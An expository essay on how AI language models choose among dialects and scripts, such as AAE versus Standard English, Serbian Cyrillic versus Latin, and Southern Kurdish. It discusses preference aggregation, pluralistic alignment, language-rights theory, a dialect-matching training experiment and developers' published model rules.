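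The rule also depends on how well off each group is to begin with, which comparisons can't reveal. Suppose the group that prefers Cyrillic gets a utility of 2 from Cyrillic and 1 from Latin, instead of 1 and 0. Its members make the same choices as before, because the difference is still 1. But now they are never worse off than the Latin group, so the rule puts every reply in Latin script. Shirali and colleagues proved that only averages, weighted or not, avoid this problem. To protect the worst-off group, a developer needs another source of information about these starting levels, such as anchor questions or a reading test.

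Personalized rewards extend the division to individuals. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version in which the reward depends on a hidden description of each user, inferred from their choices. Two AAE speakers can then receive different replies. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may still be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, but this is a weak objection to letting people choose an alphabet.

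Personalization needs evidence about each user, and a user's choices show a preference for dialect only if some of the replies they choose from are in dialect. A newcomer who asks in English for a Serbian translation has given no evidence of which script they prefer. The model must rely on what it learned from everyone else, and with a 60 to 40 split and a low β, it will almost certainly answer in Latin script.

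## Choosing what the model should do

A developer who knows that 60 percent of a community prefers Latin script still has to decide what to do about the other 40 percent. The model could write Latin for everyone, match each user's script, ask users which they prefer, or divide its replies between the scripts. Developers who never consider the question still set a policy by default. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, call the people who build such systems "language policy arbiters" because they have unusual power over whose language a system serves. They argue that having no official policy usually strengthens prestigious varieties. For example, some companies train speech recognition software on recordings of their own customers, who are not a cross-section of the population.

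### Five rules and three requests

Most of the options are versions of five rules. A model can follow the codified standard, follow the majority, match the user, let the user choose (through a setting or a question), or divide its output among varieties by quota. Three requests show how the rules differ. The first is the request in African American English (AAE) for advice about theater tickets. In the second, someone in Belgrade types *Gde je najbliža apoteka?* in Latin letters. In the third, a health worker in Kermanshah, in western Iran, asks in Southern Kurdish for "an article in Kurdish" about vaccination for a local magazine.

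| Rule | AAE request | Serbian question | Kurdish article | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codified standard | Standard American English (SAE) | Either alphabet | Probably Central Kurdish | Which rulebook applies |
| Majority | SAE | Whichever script is ahead | Kurmanji, in Latin script | Whom to count |
| Match the user | AAE | Latin | Southern Kurdish | What variety the user is writing, and how much of it |
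| Setting or question | SAE until the user chooses | A default until the user chooses | Whatever the user says the readers need | The user's answer |
| Quota | AAE in a fixed share of replies | Each script in a fixed share | Each variety in a fixed share of articles | The shares, and who gets which |

Following the codified standard makes a model predictable and suits texts for strangers. It requires little information about users, but puts the burden on people whose own usage is far from the standard. It also leaves some basic choices unsettled. Serbian has spelling rules for both Cyrillic and Latin, and although Serbia's constitution makes Cyrillic the script of official use, that doesn't settle which script a model should use for an everyday question about a pharmacy. Southern Kurdish has no role in schools or government, so a developer would probably borrow Central Kurdish, which has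 a role in both and uses a similar script. Platzgummer and colleagues warn against this. They expect some Southern Kurdish speakers to shift to Central Kurdish online and others to give up Kurdish there altogether, since most of those under 50 already know Persian or Arabic well. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

The majority rule gives the most people what they are used to, if there is a majority. No variety of Kurdish has one. Kurmanji, the largest, has 15 to 20 million of more than 40 million speakers, and following it would give the magazine in Kermanshah an article in a different variety and alphabet. Serbs use their two scripts about equally, so the winner could depend on the sample, and preference training can turn a small lead into near-total dominance. Southern Kurdish speakers would lose every vote on which Kurdish to write, and Coyne notes that majority rule is easier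 to accept when people vote on many issues and sometimes win.

Matching the user works well for the Serbian question and may suit the magazine, whose readers probably share the health worker's variety. But a model has little Southern Kurdish to learn from. Platzgummer and colleagues count about 10 hours of transcribed speech, compared with 200 for Central Kurdish, and none of the models or translation services they surveyed supports Southern Kurdish.

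Matching AAE has a different problem, which is that few messages contain it. Kou and colleagues estimate that about 12 in 10,000 English opening messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, contain one of the AAE features they checked. A detector that caught all 12 and wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the rest would flag about 100 other messages, so roughly nine in ten users who got a reply in AAE would not have written any. The researchers' own software did little better. Of the 13 flagged messages that a panel checked, only 3 were in AAE. A language model probably recognizes AAE better than a set of rules does, but AAE would be just as rare in the messages it receives. And some users who do write in AAE would rather get replies in SAE, particularly for formal tasks.

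Letting the user choose respects the person who knows most about what the reply is for. The burden falls on anyone who wants something other than the default, since they have to find the setting or answer the question. A question is worth asking when

chance of guessing wrong × harm of a wrong guess > trouble of answering

Suppose answering a question gives the user 1 unit of trouble. If the model would guess a Serb's preferred script wrongly 40 percent of the time, but the wrong script does the reader only half a unit of harm, the expected harm of guessing is 0.2 units and the model should answer without asking. If it is equally likely to choose the wrong variety of Kurdish for a magazine article, and printing the magazine with that mistake does 50 units of harm, the expected harm is 20 units and the model should ask who the readers are. With a saved setting, the user answers once for many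 conversations, but someone still has to decide which varieties to put in the menu and what to call them.

Quotas guarantee a smaller variety a minimum share, but they suit publications better than conversations. Norway's 25 percent rule for Nynorsk applies to public information as a whole, not to what each reader receives. If a chatbot used African American English in a random share of its replies, most of those replies would go to people who don't use it. Quotas make more sense for training examples or test questions. Without enough Southern Kurdish in its training data, a model can't write a usable article in it, whether it is matching the user's language or following a setting.

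A model can also apply several rules in order. It could follow an explicit instruction if there is one, otherwise consider who will read the text, then match the user's language where a wrong guess would do little harm, and use a default if none of these rules decides the matter. This approach settles the Serbian question and leads the model to ask the health worker a useful follow-up question. It does not settle the AAE request, because the user is the only reader, has given no instruction, and may or may not want the model to match their language.

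### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism for models that serve people who disagree. An *Overton pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a query. The paper counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A *steerably pluralistic* model can faithfully reflect a given attribute, such as a culture or a value, in its answers. A *distributionally pluralistic* model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is.

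Overton pluralism suits questions about language. If someone asks whether "the car needs washed" is correct, a good reply explains who accepts it and who doesn't. If someone asks in English for the Serbian word for "pharmacy", the model can give it in both alphabets. But a reply can present several opinions more easily than it can use several varieties, because each sentence needs one grammar and one spelling. Three versions of a vaccination article would leave most of the health worker's problem unsolved. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

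Later work on Overton pluralism has concentrated on opinions. In one system, Modular Pluralism, models for different communities draft answers and another model merges them. The more recent *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to cover the perspectives by itself. In both systems, one model writes the final text, so a reply could represent many communities' opinions and still express all of them in SAE.

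Matching the user and offering a setting are both forms of steerable pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* counts personalization as one too. The developer must decide which attributes to allow and how finely to divide them. Sorensen and colleagues caution that broad attributes can stereotype the people they describe or hide differences among them. For example, "African American English" covers speakers of different ages and regions, and a model told only to write AAE may overuse its best-known features.

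A proportional quota is distributional, but the majority rule is not, because it keeps only the most common answer. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations, for instance to try out a survey. They note that a distributional model would often give a harmful answer if that answer were common. They also ask whose distribution a general model such as ChatGPT should match, but do not answer the question.

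*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes that question part of the framework. It pairs each kind of pluralism with a *human reference*, meaning the population, country or subgroup whose judgments define success. Americans in general might judge a model that writes AAE on request a success, while AAE speakers judge it a failure. The survey also suggests that Overton pluralism could apply within a single group. For the Kurdish article, such a model would offer only the spellings that Southern Kurdish readers find reasonable.

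### Communication, respect and the cost of learning

These kinds of pluralism describe what a model can do, but not what its users are entitled to. Political philosophers have debated a similar question about states. Will Kymlicka and Alan Patten point out in *Language Rights and Political Theory* (2003) that a state can do without an official religion but can't avoid using some language. A model can't avoid using some language either.

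Kymlicka and Patten contrast two ways of treating linguistic minorities. Under *norm-and-accommodation*, public life has one normal language, and people who don't know it well get help, such as an interpreter. Under *official-language rights*, people may use their own language in public institutions even if they speak the majority language perfectly well. A chatbot that understands AAE but replies in SAE follows norm-and-accommodation. Nearly all AAE speakers can read SAE, so they have no claim to a reply in AAE under that approach, though they might under official-language rights.

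Philippe Van Parijs, in *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), gives the best-known argument for a common language. He welcomes the spread of English because it lets people, including those who aren't rich, argue and organize across borders. But he thinks it unfair that others spend years learning English while native speakers benefit without that effort, and he wants native speakers to bear some of the cost. A chatbot that writes in SAE gives a similar advantage to users who grew up with SAE, because it already writes as they do, whereas it writes the way AAE speakers' schools wanted them to write.

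Part of the burden is financial. Many providers charge by the token, and Platzgummer and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which most languages cost two to three times as much as English for the same content. Arabic cost up to five times as much, and Odia, an Indian language, over fifteen times. Tokenizers have changed since then, so the current figures may differ. A developer could remove this burden by charging for content instead of tokens, without having to settle any dispute about usage.

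Van Parijs also argues for *parity of esteem*. If the same group always has to switch languages when two groups meet, he finds this too much like a custom in which members of one caste always bow to another. This is a good argument for matching the user's variety, and a chatbot can adapt easily, since no person has to learn AAE or give up SAE for it to reply in AAE. However, matching conveys esteem only if users take it that way, and some AAE speakers hear a machine's imitation as mockery.

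His own remedy is to give each language a territory where it is the public language. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is a version for a particular country. That would help Serbian, which has its own state, but not AAE or Southern Kurdish. Patten's *Equal Recognition* (2014) instead defends equal support per speaker. This includes varieties without a state, but it favors large ones, because a dictionary or a set of test questions costs about as much to make for a hundred thousand people as for ten million.

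### Training a model to match

The case for matching also depends on whether a developer can train a model to match people without caricaturing them. Kou and colleagues tried this with OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, by changing the preference pairs in its direct preference optimization (DPO) stage. They first added *one-sided* pairs, which always preferred an AAE or Singlish version of a reply to the SAE version. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 of these pairs had no detectable effect beyond that of a control. With 60,000, a third of all the pairs, replies moved toward the user's dialect. However, Singlish replies used Singlish features at 1.1 to 9.5 times the user's rate, depending on the run, while AAE replies stayed below half the user's rate. Replies to SAE users also contained some dialect.

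One-sided pairs reward dialect without limit, so the researchers designed *calibrated accommodation pairs*. They took the model's own SAE reply and used rules to produce two dialect versions. The "matched" version uses about as much dialect as the user does, and the "overdone" version has dialect features in every sentence.

| User writes in | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | What the pair discourages | Share of these pairs |
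|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Matched | SAE | Ignoring the user's variety | Half |
| Dialect | Matched | Overdone | Caricature | A quarter |
| SAE | SAE | Overdone | Dialect for people who didn't use it | A quarter |

They left some dialect features out of the pairs to test whether the model would learn to match in general or only reproduce the features it was trained on. The next table gives the main results. Convergence is measured only on the features left out, and a value of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do.

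| Result on OLMo-2-1B | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on features left out of training | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Singlish in replies, relative to the user | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| AAE in replies, relative to the user | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Dialect features per 100 words for SAE users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| The same after "Please answer in Standard English" | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

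Calibrated pairs raised convergence by 0.173 over the control without giving SAE users more dialect. The model also converged toward users of Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, which were not in the pairs. The one-sided pairs in the table had a formatting fault, so the researchers rebuilt them. The rebuilt pairs raised convergence by 0.201, but they also led the model to caricature users' dialects. Its Singlish replies used Singlish features at 10.4 times the user's rate, and 95 percent of those replies used them at more than double the user's rate.

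Kou and colleagues set five criteria for success before seeing any results. The calibrated pairs met two: a minimum gain in convergence and no loss in following instructions. They failed the calibration criterion, because AAE replies were no closer to the user's level than with one-sided pairs, and the runs varied too much to establish the improvement in Singlish.

The calibrated pairs also failed on tracking, which tested whether replies contain more Singlish when the same request is written with more of it. Ideally, each extra Singlish feature in the request would add about one to the reply. The calibrated pairs added only 0.19, a weak response, while the one-sided pairs added 3.6. However, even a perfect result of 1 would have failed, because the criterion required a larger increase than the one-sided pairs produced.

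The remaining failure, and the most serious, is that the model wrote more dialect than the control did even after an explicit request for Standard English. Someone drafting a cover letter needs that request to work every time. If training a model to match makes it less responsive to instructions, it undermines the rule that lets users choose.

Removing one kind of pair at a time shows what each contributes. Without the pairs that reject overdone dialect, convergence rose by 0.583, but replies to explicit requests for Standard English contained over seven dialect features per 100 words. Without the pairs for SAE users, convergence barely rose. Perhaps the model learns to respond to the user's variety only when some pairs reward dialect and others reward SAE.

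The method did poorly on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Calibrated pairs raised convergence by 0.017, below the required 0.02, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154. A panel read 40 of this model's replies and found none exaggerated with either method, so that check could not distinguish them. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by adjusting only a small set of added weights, which may account for part of the difference. All the dialect text was generated by rules, and no AAE or Singlish speakers rated the replies as users would. The experiment shows that preference data can include limits on dialect, but it does not yet give developers a method for matching people well.

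### What developers' published rules require

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires "correct spelling, grammar, and punctuation". "Correct" could refer to the grammar of SAE or of whatever variety the reply is in. The rule is a *guideline*, the lowest of five levels of authority, so cues in the conversation can override it without an explicit instruction.

The same document favors matching users' tone. The default is professional, but for a user who writes "yooooooooo", the document gives "Yo! What's up?" as the right answer and "Hello! How can I assist you today?" as the wrong one. OpenAI's models may match tone less than the document recommends. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues measured GPT-5.3's convergence to informal writing at 0.053, although they counted features of standard informal English and not greetings. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do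 not yet fully follow the document.

Instructions from companies that build products on OpenAI's models take priority over instructions from their users. If a newspaper tells its chatbot to write only Cyrillic, a reader who asks for Latin letters will get Cyrillic, and may never learn why, because users usually can't see the company's instructions. OpenAI expects that companies which restrict users too much will lose them to competitors. Competition limits such restrictions at newspapers but not at a tax office, which has no competitors.

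OpenAI is piloting a national version for students in Estonia. Localization may not override rules above the guideline level, but the sentence about correct grammar is a guideline, so a national version could presumably define correctness in its own way. OpenAI promises to tell users when it has removed content to comply with a law, but it is unclear whether it would tell them about a change of script or dialect, which removes no content.

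Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in 2026, discusses a related conflict in which a company has told the model to respond only in formal English and a user writes in French. The model should work out whether the company cared about formality or about English, and if it can't tell, it might reply formally in both languages. Giving both versions would also work for a short answer in Serbian, but it would be odd for the AAE request, since the two replies would differ in only a few words.

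### How a rule changes the usage it follows

Making a model follow a community's usage also affects that usage, because people read what models write and sometimes adopt it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics, with or without an AI tool that suggested how to continue their sentences. With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans in both style and content. The tool also improved the Americans' efficiency more than the Indians'. The experiment was too short to show whether people keep the new style after they stop using the tool.

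Text that people write with such tools can end up in the training data of later models. Zaghouani (2026) argues in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* that models can help build dictionaries and collections of dialect text while eroding what makes the dialect distinct. In one process, which Zaghouani calls *prestige drift*, standard forms gradually replace dialect forms as software repeatedly processes a text, and each change can be too small to notice. Even careful editing can lose information. If an editor changes the Gulf Arabic spelling *chinna* to the conventional *kinna*, the spelling no longer shows which of two sounds the speaker used.

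A simple calculation suggests that the survival of a dialect form depends more on whether people keep using it than on how biased the model is. Suppose people use the form 20 percent of the time, and a model uses it a fifth as often as its training text does, or 4 percent of the time. If half of all new text comes from the model, the form falls to 12 percent of new text. The next model learns from that text and uses the form 2.4 percent of the time. If people keep writing as before, the share levels off at about 11 percent, because their writing still supplies the form. But if people come to use the form only as often as they read it, the share falls by 40 percent each round and is below 3 percent after four rounds.

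Zaghouani recommends that dialect collections consist mainly of text by people, that their makers label everything a model wrote, and that large projects consider limiting model-written text to 20 percent. In the same example, with people's habits unchanged, that limit would keep the form at about 17 percent. The paper reports no experiments, so the 20 percent limit is a judgment. Labels work better in a curated collection than on the open web, where people paste a chatbot's text without saying so.

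The five rules carry different risks for the text that later models learn from. A model that always follows the standard adds only standard text to the web, while a model that matches its users' dialect adds its own version of that dialect. If a chatbot used ten times as many Singlish features as its users do, later models could learn from the exaggerated version, and so could people who know Singlish only from the internet. Filling a quota with machine-written text would create the same problem. For a variety with little authentic writing online, such as Southern Kurdish, even a modest amount of bad synthetic text could outweigh what speakers have written. A developer whose model can't yet write the variety well may do less damage by saying so and offering the article in another variety.

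### Who may change the rule

OpenAI invites public feedback on the Model Spec but makes the revisions itself, so a community can give its view but not make the decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the goal as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Coyne points out that an organization can hand over some of its authority, as governments do when they set up independent agencies with power to supervise them. A company could ask a random panel of AAE speakers to set the default for AAE requests and promise to keep to the result, although it would still have to decide who belongs on the panel.

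A government is a poor choice to speak for Kurdish. Turkey banned the public use of Kurdish for most of the twentieth century, and Iran has promoted Persian at its expense. Platzgummer and colleagues note that such histories have made speakers of non-standard varieties distrust public projects. They suggest that civil society groups test models and report where a model imposes a standard. They also warn that one faction may use the review to police what counts as authentic speech. Zaghouani's guidelines offer a partial safeguard. They recommend choosing reviewers from different parts of the community and recording their disagreements as signs of variation instead of resolving them.

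People who want to contest a rule need evidence of what it does. Speakers of Southern Kurdish could send a chatbot a hundred requests in their variety and count the replies that come back in Central Kurdish. This would take little effort, but it wouldn't show whether the training data or a hidden instruction was responsible. The difference matters because a company can rewrite an instruction in minutes, but it needs people who write Southern Kurdish to supply new training data. That gives them some leverage, since they can refuse to supply text unless they have a say in how the company uses it. If they refuse, though, the model will go on writing their variety badly.

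Platzgummer and colleagues also want governments to require companies to report the *dialect gap*, which is how much worse a model performs in dialects. They think European law may already help. If a public office uses an AI system that can't understand citizens who write in a non-standard variety, it might violate their right not to be discriminated against. This argument is stronger for being understood in dialect than for being answered in it.

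Some communities can change a model themselves. Researchers working with institutions in South Tyrol fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper to turn spoken dialect into written Standard German, and cut its word error rate from 56 to 12 percent. They didn't need OpenAI to change its policy, because anyone can download and adapt Whisper. Most communities lack the money and recordings to do this, and the leading chatbots can't be downloaded.

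Disputes about who sets a default matter less when users can easily change it. A Serb who dislikes the default alphabet only has to change it once. The health worker in Kermanshah can't switch to Southern Kurdish until some model writes it well, so for that community, decisions about training data matter more than the default.
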